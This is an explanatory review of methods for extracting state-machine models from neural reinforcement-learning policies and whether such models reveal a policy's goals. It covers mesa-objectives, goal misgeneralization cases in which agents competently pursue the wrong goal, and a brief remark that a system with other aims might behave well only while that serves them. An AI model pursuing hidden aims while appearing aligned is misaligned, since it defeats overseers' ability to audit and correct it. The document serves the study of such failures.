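# Can state-machine models extracted from a neural policy reveal its goals?

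## What is a state-machine model of a policy, and what would count as its goal?

A policy is the rule an agent, such as a game-playing program or a robot's controller, uses to choose actions from what it observes. Today it is usually a neural network with a very large number of weights, which nobody can read directly. A state-machine model is a much smaller diagram or table that represents the policy as a limited number of states, sometimes few enough to draw on a page, and the moves between them. Researchers extract these models from trained networks, or from records of a network's behaviour, so that people can inspect them and software can check them. Whether a model shows which outcome the policy steers towards, or only what the policy usually does, depends partly on how the model was extracted and partly on what one means by a goal.

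### Agents, environments and memory

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes a loop in which the agent acts, receives an observation from the environment, and updates its internal state before acting again. The usual mathematical model of this loop is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function, a reward function and a discount factor. The transition function gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. "Markov" refers to the assumption that earlier history doesn't change these probabilities. The reward function assigns a number to each step, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

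Training searches for a policy with a high expected return, the discounted sum of rewards r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. In Murphy's example, γ = 0.99, so a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that reaches it in 15 steps and 0.84 to one that takes 17. Discounting therefore favours reaching the reward sooner, and at γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts.

Many agents do not see the full state. An agent in a maze may see only what lies in front of it, and the same view of a door can occur in several places that call for different moves, so the agent needs memory. One common solution is a recurrent neural network, which carries a list of numbers, called its memory vector or hidden state, from each step to the next. As *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (Koul, Fern and Greydanus, 2018) describes, the network extracts features from the observation, combines them with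 the current memory vector to produce a new one, and computes actions from the memory. People want to replace the vector with something finite mainly because it can take a continuum of values and no designer gave its entries a meaning.

### A thermostat as a machine

A finite-state machine has a fixed, finite number of states and is in exactly one of them at any time. Its next state depends only on its current state and the latest input. A Moore machine is a finite-state machine in which each state also has an output, which is an action when the machine models a policy. Koul and colleagues define a Moore machine by its states, starting state, possible observations, actions, a transition function that maps a state and an observation to the next state, and a function that maps each state to an action.

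The thermostat in AGH's *Sequential Logic Circuits II*, a laboratory exercise for engineering students, is a good first example. It holds a room near 22 °C. Heating comes on below 20 °C and goes off above 22 °C; cooling comes on above 24 °C and goes off below 22 °C. If the sensors report only which of four temperature bands the room is in, three states are enough. Each cell of the table gives the next state.

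| State | Action | Below 20 °C | 20–22 °C | 22–24 °C | Above 24 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | heating on | Heat | Heat | Idle | Cool |
| Idle | both off | Heat | Idle | Idle | Cool |
| Cool | cooling on | Heat | Idle | Cool | Cool |

At 21 °C the thermostat keeps heating if it is in Heat and stays off if it is in Idle. Its action depends on the state as well as the temperature because the state records the one fact about the past that matters here. A recurrent policy's memory vector also records information about the past, but with far more numbers.

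A labelled Markov chain looks similar but has no inputs or choices. *Perturbation equivalence in labelled Markov chains* (Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a finite set of states, each with a label and a probability distribution over next states. *Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems* (2025) sets out how fixing a policy turns an MDP into such a chain. Once the policy determines how actions are chosen, only probabilities remain. The chain has the same states as the MDP if the policy depends only on the current state, but if the policy depends on history, each state of the chain is a whole history.

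Suppose someone logs the thermostat's state once a minute through January and finds that Heat changes to Idle after one minute in ten, and Idle changes to Heat after two in ten. Treated as a Markov chain, these invented figures imply that the heating runs two thirds of the time. The chain is only an approximation, since the chance of leaving Heat really depends on how warm the room already is. More importantly, it has no Cool state, because Cool never appears in the January log, so it doesn't cover a hot afternoon as the Moore machine in the table does. The chain describes the thermostat and the January room together, and its probabilities alone don't show how much of the behavior is due to each.

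### Three things people call a goal

In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett denies that a thermostat has the goal of keeping a room near its set temperature, though most people would say it does. His example is a thermostat that keeps a room close to 68 °F because its switch closes at 66 °F and opens at 70 °F. That description explains everything the device does without treating 68 °F as a target, so in his view it should replace talk of goals. Under Bennett's "unity condition", a system has a genuine goal only if a single explanation in terms of goals covers some range of its inputs and outputs that no single physical explanation can cover. A device that also lit the stove when the boiler failed and closed the shutters in a storm would come closer to meeting this condition, because those actions have little in common except that they help keep the room at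 the target temperature.

Bennett's condition is awkward for extracted machines because the smaller the table that reproduces a policy, the less a goal seems needed to explain it. One can reply that a table with inputs like "enemy near" or "door visible" is hardly a physical account, because it leaves out the great deal of processing needed to detect those conditions. But then much of what matters may lie outside the table.

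The everyday idea of a goal has two parts, a mental state and a pattern of behaviour. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) treats having a goal, such as running the Boston marathon, as having a mental state that orients behaviour towards what is likely to achieve it. In a trained network, the internal state and the behaviour can correspond to different goals, and the reward that the developers used in training is a third candidate for the network's goal. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, gave the candidates separate names.

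They call the criterion by which training selects among possible networks the base objective. In reinforcement learning it is usually the expected return. The evidence for it is the easiest to get, since a developer can read the reward function and list the training environments. However, it describes the process that produced the policy, and once training has ended the policy's actions no longer depend on it. Hubinger and colleagues compare a bottle cap, which a designer optimized for keeping water in and which optimizes nothing itself. (Whether the reward captured what the developers really wanted is yet another question.)

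A system's behavioural objective is what its behaviour appears to optimize. More formally, it is the reward that perfect inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour, would recover. By this definition, even the bottle cap has the objective of behaving like a bottle cap. A behavioural objective is informative only if it is much simpler than the behaviour it summarizes and still predicts what the system does in new situations. The relevant evidence is therefore what the system chooses when its situation varies.

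Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, collected such evidence on a large scale. They trained agents to reach an object of a particular shape and colour in a maze, some in one stage and others in two stages with different targets. They then tested each agent in mazes containing two objects, covering all 276 pairings of 24 objects, and recorded which object it reached first over 100 episodes per pairing. For 108 agents, they fitted one score per object, so that the difference between two scores gave the probability of choosing one over the other. The scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice for about 90% of pairs left out of the fitting. This consistency, which nothing in training required, is good evidence that these agents have stable preferences over outcomes, although it comes from one kind of maze and the scores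 are a summary of choices.

Varying a task can also reveal influences on an agent's behaviour that don't show up in its success rate. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had a language model navigate small grids to a goal square. Rotating or reflecting the grid did not significantly change its performance. When they added a key that opened nothing, the agent still reached the goal in almost 99% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17% of them, and three quarters of its wasted moves were towards the key. The researchers warn that behaviour is limited evidence of goals, because consistent failure may reflect weak ability, and a system with other aims might behave well for as long as that served them.

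A network has what Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-objective only if it searches through possible outputs or plans and ranks them by a criterion explicitly represented inside the network. A weaker and more testable claim is that some internal representation of a target directs the network's actions, whether or not it searches. To support that claim, researchers have to examine the network's internals and change something in them.

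*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) did this with a network whose training mazes always had cheese in the top-right region. In a layer halfway through the network, the activity of eleven of the 128 channels tracked the cheese's location. The researchers replaced the activity in these channels with activity from a different maze. This changed the network's preferred move at a key junction in 40% of cases when the cheese was elsewhere in the second maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. Setting just one of 32,768 activations to a high value was often enough to send the agent towards the corresponding part of the maze. The control was partial, and moving the real cheese worked better, so other parts of the network must also carry information about its location. Still, this kind of experiment shows that a representation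 directs actions, which a record of behaviour alone cannot show.

A machine built from behaviour tells us most directly about the behavioural objective. It records what the policy does after which observations, and its arrows show where that behaviour leads. It contains no information about the training reward unless someone adds it. Extracting a machine from a recurrent network's memory vector, as Koul and colleagues do, reveals somewhat more about the network's internals, because the machine's states correspond to regions of the network's memory. Even then, finding a state that coincides with "heading for the cheese" does not show that the state causes the agent to go there.

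### A wrong goal or lost competence

The distinction between these senses matters most in situations unlike those the policy was trained on. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that earns reward for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. The goals "reach a door" and "reach something red" fit its training equally well. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors, the agent might go to the doors, or it might move just as skilfully towards the red objects.

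The second outcome is goal misgeneralization, in which a policy competently pursues, in new situations, a goal that coincided with the intended one only during training. Langosco, Koch and colleagues, who also trained the maze network described above, gave the first demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). In one, an agent that had always found a coin at the end of the level during training ran past the coin when it was elsewhere. Under their formal definition, a policy's goal has misgeneralized if the policy earns little reward in the new environment and its behaviour there is more probable for an agent pursuing some reward than for a "device", a policy that optimizes nothing. This comparison resembles Bennett's question about the thermostat, and its result depends on which rewards and devices one considers plausible beforehand.

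*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) also requires that the policy could still achieve the intended goal in the new setting, meaning that a little more tuning would get it to do so. The policy's behaviour has to be consistent with some other goal and inconsistent with the intended one, but the policy need not represent any goal internally, so the definition concerns behavioural objectives.

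One of their cases shows both kinds of failure in the same agent. The agent was rewarded for visiting coloured spheres in the right order, and it learned to follow an expert bot that knew the order. When the researchers turned its view upside down, it lost competence and got stuck near the top of the map. When they instead replaced the expert with a bot that took a wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully past every obstacle and collected repeated penalties. It scored worse than if it had done nothing, so a competent policy with the wrong goal can do more damage than an incompetent one.

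In a policy that plans ahead, incompetence and wrong goals come from different parts of the policy. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a policy with one learned model of how the world changes and another of how good each state is. Improving the first model would probably reduce incompetence, but it would do little for a policy whose second model is wrong. Most trained policies are not divided this neatly, and *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) notes that the two failures are often hard to tell apart in practice.

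### Two rival answers

One possible explanation for why a small machine can reproduce a policy well is that it keeps what drives the policy and drops the noise. Koul and colleagues hypothesize that, in many cases, the continuous memory of a recurrent policy is tracking one or more discrete concepts, though they add that not every recurrent policy will have a compact form. If they are right, extraction reveals those concepts, and a reader can follow the machine's transitions to see what the policy steers towards.

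On the other view, the machine records regularities of the training situations, and the reader supplies the goal. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) supports part of this view. A simple model that imitates a policy draws only on the situations in the example runs, so it may fail in new ones. Even a model with reasonable fidelity, meaning one that reproduces the policy closely, is still an approximation. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) goes further. It asks whether a mouse that runs to a piece of cheese wants that piece, any cheese, or simply an end to its hunger, and argues that neither behaviour nor internal probes can settle such questions in general. It concludes that goal-directedness measures how well a formal model fits a system and is not an objective property of the system. That conclusion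 is stronger than the paper's examples require, since replacing the cheese with bread would distinguish some of these goals, although someone has to run that test.

In another experiment, Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples while monsters chased it. The training episodes lasted only 25 steps, and monsters were almost always present. The agent learned to pick up shields, which was sensible under those conditions. In 200-step episodes, it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, at the expense of apples. A state machine built from the short episodes would show the agent fetching shields when monsters are present, and a reader would naturally label that "protecting itself". Only a machine built from data that included steps without monsters could show that the agent still collects shields when there are none.

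## How is a finite machine extracted from a neural policy?

Extraction methods differ in how much access to the policy they need. Quantized bottleneck insertion rebuilds part of the network, so it needs the weights. Query-based methods only need a way to run the network on inputs the researcher chooses. State merging needs only a log of what the policy observed and did, which may be all an outside auditor has. All of these methods produce a table like the thermostat's, but what a row represents depends on the method.

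### Rounding the memory to a finite set of codes

Koul and colleagues begin with a recurrent policy that already performs well. (They also tried training networks with discrete memory from scratch, but could not get good results on Atari games.) They run the policy in its environment and record, at every step, the observation, the features that the network extracts from it and the memory vector. On these records they train two autoencoders, one for the features and one for the memory vectors. An autoencoder is a network that passes its input through a narrow middle layer and learns to reconstruct the input on the other side. Here each unit in the middle layer can take only the values −1, 0 and +1. With an encoder E and a decoder D, the output for an input x is

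b(x) = D(quantize(E(x))),

where quantize(E(x)) is a code from a finite list. Eight units allow 3⁸ = 6,561 codes, of which a policy typically uses a small fraction.

Rounding makes training harder because training adjusts weights by following slopes, and a rounded value has a slope of zero almost everywhere. The researchers use a common workaround, the straight-through estimator, which rounds when computing outputs but ignores the rounding when computing slopes. The usual activation function, tanh, is steep around zero, so its output seldom settles on the middle value. The researchers replace it with φ(x) = 1.5 tanh(x) + 0.5 tanh(−3x), which is flat around zero.

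Next, the researchers insert the autoencoders into the policy. The feature autoencoder goes between the feature extractor and the recurrent part of the network, and the memory autoencoder goes into the loop that carries memory from one step to the next. The network would behave exactly as before if reconstruction were perfect, but in practice the autoencoders introduce small errors that can build up around the loop. If performance drops, the researchers fine-tune the modified network on the original's recorded runs. They train it to match the original's probabilities for all the actions, which they found much more stable than training it to copy only the chosen action.

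Finally, they run the modified network and log the previous memory code, the feature code, the new memory code and the action at each step. If p memory codes and q feature codes occur in the log, the machine is a table with p rows and q columns. Each cell gives the next memory code, or is blank if that combination never occurred.

### Minimizing a machine by hand

The table usually has more rows than necessary because several codes can lead to the same behaviour. Minimization merges these codes. In an invented example, a delivery robot works in a corridor with a shelf at the left end and a hatch at the right. Its network uses five memory codes, A to E, and three feature codes, which an analyst has labelled by looking at the camera images. Each cell gives the next memory code, and the robot then performs that code's action.

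| Code | Action | Corridor | Shelf | Hatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | left | B | D | A |
| B | left | C | E | A |
| C | left | B | D | C |
| D | right | E | D | A |
| E | right | D | E | B |

A method called partition refinement first groups the codes by action, which gives {A, B, C} and {D, E}. It then checks whether, for each observation, all the codes in a group lead to the same next group. In the corridor, A, B and C all lead to codes in the first group. At the shelf they lead to D, E and D, which are all in the second group, and at the hatch they lead back to the first. D and E also lead to the same group as each other in every column. No group needs splitting, so two states remain. In one the robot moves left until it sees the shelf, and in the other it moves right until it sees the hatch.

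Calling these states "fetch" and "deliver" would be the reader's interpretation, because the machine contains only two actions, three observation codes and the transitions between two states. A robot that carries returned goods from the hatch to the shelf could have the same table with the names swapped. A robot that patrols the corridor and carries nothing could also have the same table.

The result is also sensitive to small errors. Changing one of the fifteen cells can keep all five states separate. Suppose C leads to C at the shelf instead of to D. C now differs from A and B, so the first group splits into {A, B} and {C}. In the corridor, A leads to B and B leads to C, so A and B must separate too. D and E must then separate because they lead to A and B at the hatch.

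Blank cells, by contrast, make merging easier. If the hatch never appeared in the log while the memory held code C, C could merge with A and B, and the merged state would then have a definite next state for a situation that nobody had observed. Koul and colleagues minimize their tables with Paull and Unger's 1959 method for machines with unspecified entries. They also merge observation codes that have the same effect in every state.

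### Checks against known machines

Koul and colleagues first tested the procedure on tasks for which they knew the right machine. In these Mode Counter tasks, the environment is always in one of four hidden modes, and the agent earns its reward only if it picks the action matching the current mode at every step. In the Amnesia version, each observation reveals the mode, so the agent needs no memory. In Blind, the observations carry no information, but the modes follow a fixed schedule that the agent can track by counting. Tracker requires both memory and observations, because the observations are informative only when a new mode begins.

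The researchers tried four combinations of code sizes on each task. In eleven of the twelve cases, the minimized machine matched the known one exactly, with four states for Amnesia and ten for each of the others. The exception was Tracker with the smallest codes, which gave 50 states and 98% accuracy. Inserting either autoencoder alone left performance perfect, so the failure came from their combined errors. The successful machines also showed how each policy used its memory. Blind's machine had a single observation code, so nothing the agent saw could affect its actions. In Amnesia's machine, each observation led to the same state whatever the previous state.

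The second check used the seven Tomita grammars, a standard set of rules for which strings of 0s and 1s are acceptable. The policy reads a string and has two actions, "accept" and "reject". For five of the grammars, the method extracted the known minimal machine with both code sizes the researchers tried, 8 and 16 units.

Grammar 5 accepts strings with an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s, which a machine can check with four states. With the 16-unit code, the procedure reduced 316 codes to the correct four states, but with the 8-unit code it ended with 115 states and 96% accuracy. (The paper's text mentions only grammar 6 as an exception, but its results show that grammar 5 is one too.) The trained network classified every test string correctly, so the error came from the extraction. As in the altered robot table, a slightly wrong code can prevent many states from being merged.

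Grammar 6 accepts strings in which the number of 1s minus the number of 0s is a multiple of three, so a three-state machine is enough. The procedure gave 12 states with the smaller code and 11 with the larger. The network was only 99% accurate, and the 11-state machine had the same accuracy. The extra states may therefore reflect real faults in the network, in which case a perfect three-state machine would have been a less faithful model of it. An analyst who sees a surprisingly large machine has to work out why it is so large, and for most policies there is no known correct machine to compare it with.

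### Asking the network about chosen inputs

*Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples* (Angluin, 1987) introduced the L* algorithm, which starts with one state and adds others only when it has to, whereas minimization starts with many states and merges them. L* learns an automaton that accepts or rejects strings, which amounts to a Moore machine with two outputs. *Exactly Learning Regular Languages with Membership and Equivalence Queries* (Worrell, 2017) explains the two types of question that the learner asks a "teacher". In a membership query, the learner asks whether a string belongs to the language, the set of strings that the automaton should accept. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a complete automaton. If it is wrong, the teacher returns a counterexample, a string that the automaton misclassifies.

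The learner stores the answers to its membership queries in an observation table, with a row for each prefix (the beginning of a string) and a column for each ending. Each cell records whether the prefix followed by the ending is in the language. Two prefixes with different rows must lead to different states, because at least one ending completes a string in the language after one prefix but not after the other.

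*Emergent Neural Automaton Policies* (Pan, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a paper on robot control, works through an example using the language of strings with an even number of a's and an even number of b's, which is Tomita's grammar 5 in other letters. The learner needs at least two states because the empty string is in the language and "a" isn't. Its first automaton wrongly rejects "bb", which the teacher returns as a counterexample. The learner had treated "a" and "b" as equivalent, but appending "a" to each gives "aa", which is in the language, and "ba", which isn't. It therefore adds the ending "a" as a column to tell them apart. The resulting three-state automaton wrongly accepts "abb", and correcting that requires a fourth state and the ending "b".

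| Prefix | No ending | Ending "a" | Ending "b" |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty | accept | reject | reject |
| a | reject | accept | reject |
| b | reject | reject | accept |
| ab | reject | reject | reject |

The four rows are all different and correspond to the four combinations of odd and even counts, although nobody programmed the learner to track odd and even. Each state in this table is a class of histories with the same future, which is the same equivalence that minimization finds.

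Learning an automaton is much easier when the learner can choose its own questions, as L* does. The number of steps L* needs grows only polynomially with the size of the automaton. By contrast, *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024) notes that finding the smallest automaton that fits a fixed set of accepted and rejected strings is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known.

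*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) uses a trained recurrent network as the teacher. Running the network on a string answers a membership query. Equivalence queries are harder to answer, because the network and the automaton could differ on any of infinitely many strings.

Their solution is to build a second, rougher automaton from the network's memory. Each of its states is a region of the space of memory vectors, and at first the whole space is one region. The program explores the rough automaton and the L* automaton side by side. When it finds a conflict between the two, it runs the relevant strings through the network to see which is wrong. If the L* automaton is wrong, the string becomes a counterexample. If the rough automaton is wrong, the program splits one of its regions and starts again. The process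 ends when the two automata agree or time runs out. Every counterexample is genuine, because the network has classified the string, but agreement between the two automata doesn't prove that either matches the network.

This method recovered all seven Tomita grammars in under two seconds each. But the network for grammar 6 was only 99.94% accurate on a set of held-out strings, so the automaton, which matched the grammar exactly, must have disagreed with the network on some of them. The automaton captured the rule that the network had nearly learned and left out the network's mistakes. This is useful for describing the rule, but an auditor might be looking for those mistakes.

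In other cases, the search for counterexamples exposed mistakes. Weiss and colleagues trained a network to recognize simple email addresses, and it reached 100% accuracy on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. Within seconds, the search found that the network also accepted "25.net" and "2hs.net", which contain no @ sign. Random sampling found no errors in 400 seconds. Another network, trained on balanced parentheses, classified all of its roughly 44,600 training strings correctly, but the search found an unbalanced string that the network accepted. The automaton extracted from this network was almost correct for balanced parentheses up to a limited nesting depth.

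For the email network, the automaton itself was of little use. After nearly three minutes it had 134 states, and its performance on the training strings was close to random. The list of counterexamples exposed the network's fault, but only when compared with a definition of an email address. Without that definition, an auditor would have learned that the network accepts "25.net" but not that this was an error.

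To apply L* to a policy, the learner queries which action the policy takes after a sequence of observations, then uses the answers to build a Moore machine with more than two outputs. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers* extends the approach to Moore machines and to transformers, the type of network behind most language models. The observations must be discrete symbols, and the learner may query sequences that the environment could never produce. The answers to those queries correctly describe the network, but they may add states to the machine that the agent would never enter in use.

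### Learning from a log

State merging is a form of passive learning, which uses existing data and does not query the system. Von Berg and Aichernig (2025) describe the general procedure in *Extending AALpy with Passive Learning*, a paper on an open-source library for learning automata. The program first arranges the logged sequences of inputs and outputs in a prefix tree, in which sequences with the same beginning share a branch. This tree reproduces the log exactly and predicts nothing else. The program then generalizes by merging pairs of nodes.

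One merge can force others. Suppose the delivery robot's log begins with a long stretch of "corridor, left". If the program merges the first node of the tree with the second, the nodes that follow them must also merge, because the same observation and action lead to both. The whole stretch collapses into a single state with a loop, which predicts that the robot would continue left along a corridor of any length. To limit the number of comparisons, the program keeps a set of states it has judged distinct. It compares each neighbouring node with these states and either merges it into one of them or adds it to the set.

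When a policy or its environment involves chance, two nodes rarely have identical futures, so the program needs a statistical test. Carrasco and Oncina (1994) supplied one in the Alergia algorithm, which they presented in *Learning Stochastic Regular Grammars by Means of a State Merging Method*. If an event followed f₁ of n₁ visits to one node and f₂ of n₂ visits to another, the nodes count as compatible when

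|f₁/n₁ − f₂/n₂| < √(½ ln(2/α)) · (1/√n₁ + 1/√n₂),

where α sets how strict the test is. The program applies the same test to the nodes that follow, and merges the pair only if all of them pass. A later version, IOAlergia, handles systems with inputs, so it can compare how often a policy chose each action after the same observation.

If the robot went left on 90 of 100 visits to one node and on 15 of 25 visits to another, the proportions are 0.90 and 0.60, a difference of 0.30. With α = 0.05 the limit is about 0.41, so the nodes pass and may merge. If the log were four times as long and the proportions the same, the limit would fall to about 0.20 and the nodes would stay separate. The machine therefore depends on the length of the log as well as on the policy. If a policy behaves differently in rare circumstances, the machine may have no separate state for them because the log has too little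 data to distinguish them from common ones.

Some problems remain however long the log is. In 1967 E. Mark Gold studied a learner that sees strings from an unknown language one at a time and guesses the language after each. The learner succeeds if its guesses eventually stop changing and are correct. Gold proved that no learner can succeed from positive examples alone on every language in a class that contains all finite languages and at least one infinite one. The languages that finite-state machines can recognize form such a class.

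The proof starts with a learner that succeeds on every finite language. The learner sees "a" repeatedly until it guesses the language containing only "a", then "aa" until it guesses the language containing those two strings, then "aaa", and so on. Every string of a's eventually appears, so the examples are a fair presentation of the infinite language of all such strings. But the learner never learns that language, because it never stops changing its guess. A learner that guessed the infinite language early on would instead fail on one of the finite ones, because no positive example could correct it. Examples of strings outside the language would remove the difficulty. Johnson (2004) points out that people disagree about what the theorem shows, particularly in debates about how children learn language, but the mathematical result is secure.

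A policy's log is somewhat more informative than a list of positive examples. If a deterministic policy went left after some history, we know it would not have gone right. But the log has no information about histories that never occurred, so machines that differ only on those histories fit it equally well. Frequencies also help to rule out machines. If a machine would produce some sequence once in a hundred runs and the sequence is missing from ten thousand, that is strong evidence against the machine. *Learning deterministic regular grammars from stochastic samples in polynomial time* (Carrasco and Oncina, 1999) shows that an algorithm can use random samples from a probabilistic automaton to identify the structure of the smallest automaton that generates them. This result assumes that the samples come from the process one wants to identify. A log from a robot's usual workplace samples the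 robot's behavior only in that workplace, much as the January log described the thermostat only in a cold room.

*Learning Algorithms in the Limit* (2025) considers a learner that sees only a restricted range of inputs. Most states then remain indistinguishable, so ordinary merging becomes unreliable. The paper proposes merging the most similar pair of states first, and only where the data positively support the merger. It also proves that this strategy can fail to reach the right answer, even with unrestricted inputs.

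### Controllers that software can verify

Alergia is one of two extraction methods in Lexpop, a system presented in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026). Lexpop is for planning problems with a known model in which the agent sees only part of the environment's state. It first trains a recurrent policy by reinforcement learning, then samples about a million steps of the policy's behaviour and fits a finite-state controller to them. The controller's action depends on both its memory state, or "node", and the current observation.

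The second extraction method trains another network to imitate the policy. The imitator has a fixed number of memory nodes, and at each step it computes a probability of moving to each one. Sampling a single node would block the gradients that training needs, so the imitator uses a Gumbel softmax, which adds random noise to the nodes' scores and produces a smooth blend of nodes. This blend gets closer to a single choice as training goes on. After training, a program feeds every combination of node and observation into the imitator and records the probabilities of each action and each next node. The resulting table is complete, but some of its entries may be extrapolations by the imitator.

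Hudák and colleagues designed this method partly to fix weaknesses they see in quantized bottlenecks. The number of possible codes grows exponentially with the number of units, memory updates cannot be random, and the straight-through estimator gives biased gradients.

Once the controller is finite, a program called Storm can combine it with the model of the environment to form a Markov chain. Each state of the chain pairs an environment state with a memory node. Storm can calculate the chain's expected reward, or its chance of reaching a target, without simulation. The table shows averages over ten training runs for five of the seven single-environment problems. Higher values are better, and the number of memory nodes is in brackets.

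| Problem | Environment states | Observations | Neural policy (simulated) | Alergia controller | Gumbel controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 4,800 | 22 | 8.86 | 8.52 (20) | 8.54 (3) |
| Rocks | 11,000 | 2,700 | −48.17 | −51.49 (6) | −48.70 (3) |
| Network | 117,000 | 3,700 | −12.56 | −13.76 (11) | −12.71 (3) |
| Evade | 314,000 | 158,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 (4) | 0.84 (3) |
| Drone | 520,000 | 889 | 0.61 | 0.58 (5) | 0.58 (3) |

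The controllers perform almost as well as the networks. On the larger problems they also beat SAYNT, a leading planner that works directly from the model. SAYNT reached 0.40 on the drone problem, although it did much better than the controllers on the rocks problem. These results are good evidence that policies for sizeable problems can often work with very little memory.

These results are weaker evidence that the controllers are easy to understand. The researchers capped the Gumbel controllers at three nodes, but even three nodes can make a large table when the action also depends on the observation. For the evade problem, three nodes and 158,000 observations give up to 474,000 combinations, too many for a person to read, though Storm can process them. Storm's calculation also applies only to the controller, not to the original network. That is enough for Lexpop's users, who would deploy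 the controller, but it gives no guarantee to someone auditing the network. Finally, the calculation gives the probability that the controller reaches a target somebody has specified, so it doesn't identify what the network was steering towards.

Some policies are also hard to compress. In a harder set of tests, Hudák and colleagues looked for a single controller that would do well in the worst of many variants of a task. On an obstacle-avoidance problem with 7,056 variants, the performance gap between the network and the controller extracted from it widened as the network improved. An imitator with continuous memory matched the network, so the controller's finite memory caused the gap. The controller was limited to ten nodes, and the experiment does not show whether fifty would have been enough.

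### Machines from robot demonstrations

L* is also difficult to apply to physical robots, because camera images and joint positions do not come as symbols and recorded demonstrations cannot be queried. Pan and colleagues' Emergent Neural Automaton Policies (ENAP) adapts L* to this setting. A clustering algorithm first groups similar observations, and each cluster becomes a symbol. A recurrent network then condenses the history up to each moment into a vector, and ENAP treats histories with sufficiently similar vectors as the same state.

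ENAP replaces the membership query with a search of the demonstrations for moments with a similar history, and collects the actions and next steps that followed. It replaces the equivalence query with a check that some path through the machine fits each test recording, with actions close enough to the recorded ones. If no path fits, the part of the recording up to the point of failure becomes a counterexample. The procedure has the form of L*, but it uses only recorded behavior, so it can't find out what the robot would have done in a situation that no demonstration contains.

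The finished machine outputs an average action for the current state and symbol, and a second neural network, the residual network, adds a correction based on the full observation. On a simulated peg-insertion task, the combination succeeded in 63.2% of trials when it used a general-purpose image encoder, compared with 53.1% for the best competitor trained on the same demonstrations. Pan and colleagues also extracted a machine from the internal features of FLOWER, a large pre-trained robot policy. The resulting system completed a fixed sequence of five household-style tasks in 96.8% of trials, compared with 90.6% for FLOWER itself.

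Some of the machines look purposeful. The one for peg insertion has a transition that returns the robot to an earlier state to try again when an insertion fails. This is better evidence of a target than a fixed sequence of moves would be, because the robot's next move depends on whether the peg went in. However, the readable names on the diagrams, such as "Hold", are interpretations, just as "fetch" and "deliver" were. They came from GPT, a language model that labelled the clusters from representative examples.

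The machine for stacking Lego bricks contains a decision point, a state from which the next state depends on the observation. After the "grasp" state, the robot follows one of two branches, depending on where the brick started. According to Pan and colleagues, the residual network implicitly guides this choice, because its precise action leads to an observation that fits only one of the branches. The diagram shows both branches but omits much of what selects between them. Different image encoders also produced different machines for the same task. The researchers accept this because they judge a machine by how well the robot performs with it. To read a goal from the diagram, someone would have to check which features stay the same when the encoder changes.

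### Inside the network or outside it

Koul and colleagues contrast their approach with earlier ones, in which the extracted machine is separate from the network and serves only as a proxy for its behaviour. Once inserted, the codes are part of the network's own computation and are the modified policy's only memory, so they alone carry information from one step to the next. A researcher could test whether the state causes the behaviour by overwriting the code at a chosen moment and seeing whether the robot turns round, much as other researchers overwrote activity in the maze-solving network to redirect it.

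Its result would apply to the modified network. The original network has a continuous memory, and fine-tuning may have changed how the modified one reaches its decisions, even where their actions match. Drawing conclusions about the original would require showing that similar changes to its memory vector have similar effects.

A machine that only imitates a network's behavior doesn't show how to intervene on the network's internal states. L* groups input histories into states, and the network may represent histories in the same group quite differently. Weiss and colleagues examine the network's memory only to search for counterexamples, and the automaton they return is the one L* built from the network's outputs. Both of Lexpop's methods treat the policy as a black box, so overwriting a node in a Lexpop controller changes what the controller does but provides no evidence about the network.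 ENAP's machine is a working component of a new policy, so intervening on its state would provide evidence about that policy, but not about the people or the earlier policy that supplied the demonstrations.

Even for an inserted machine, minimization weakens the connection to the network. The robot's "left" state combines three codes that the network keeps distinct. For example, the network might enter code B only after the robot passes a charging point. If that makes no difference to any logged action, minimization discards the distinction, even though it may be the only sign of something the network tracks. The full table of codes is harder to read, but a researcher looking for a goal that has not yet affected behaviour should keep it.

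## Which states may be merged, and what does each way of merging lose?

Minimizing a Moore machine merges memory codes that lead to the same actions whatever the agent observes next, without considering rewards. Planning researchers usually group environment states instead, ignoring differences that don't matter for earning a reward. Both methods produce a state abstraction, which maps many concrete states to one abstract state, and either can produce a diagram small enough to read. But they drop different information, and one of them may drop the evidence of a wrong goal.

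### Equal rewards and equal futures

The strictest criterion in common use is bisimulation. Take an MDP with rewards R(s, a) and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), and divide its states into classes. The division is a bisimulation if any two states s and t in the same class meet two conditions for every action a:

R(s, a) = R(t, a), and

P(C | s, a) = P(C | t, a) for every class C,

where P(C | s, a) is the total probability of moving from s into C. The definition refers to the classes it is meant to define, but a program can find the coarsest such division by partition refinement, splitting the states first by reward and then by their chances of reaching each class. Dean and Givan (1997), in *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, adapted their algorithm from known ones for minimizing automata.

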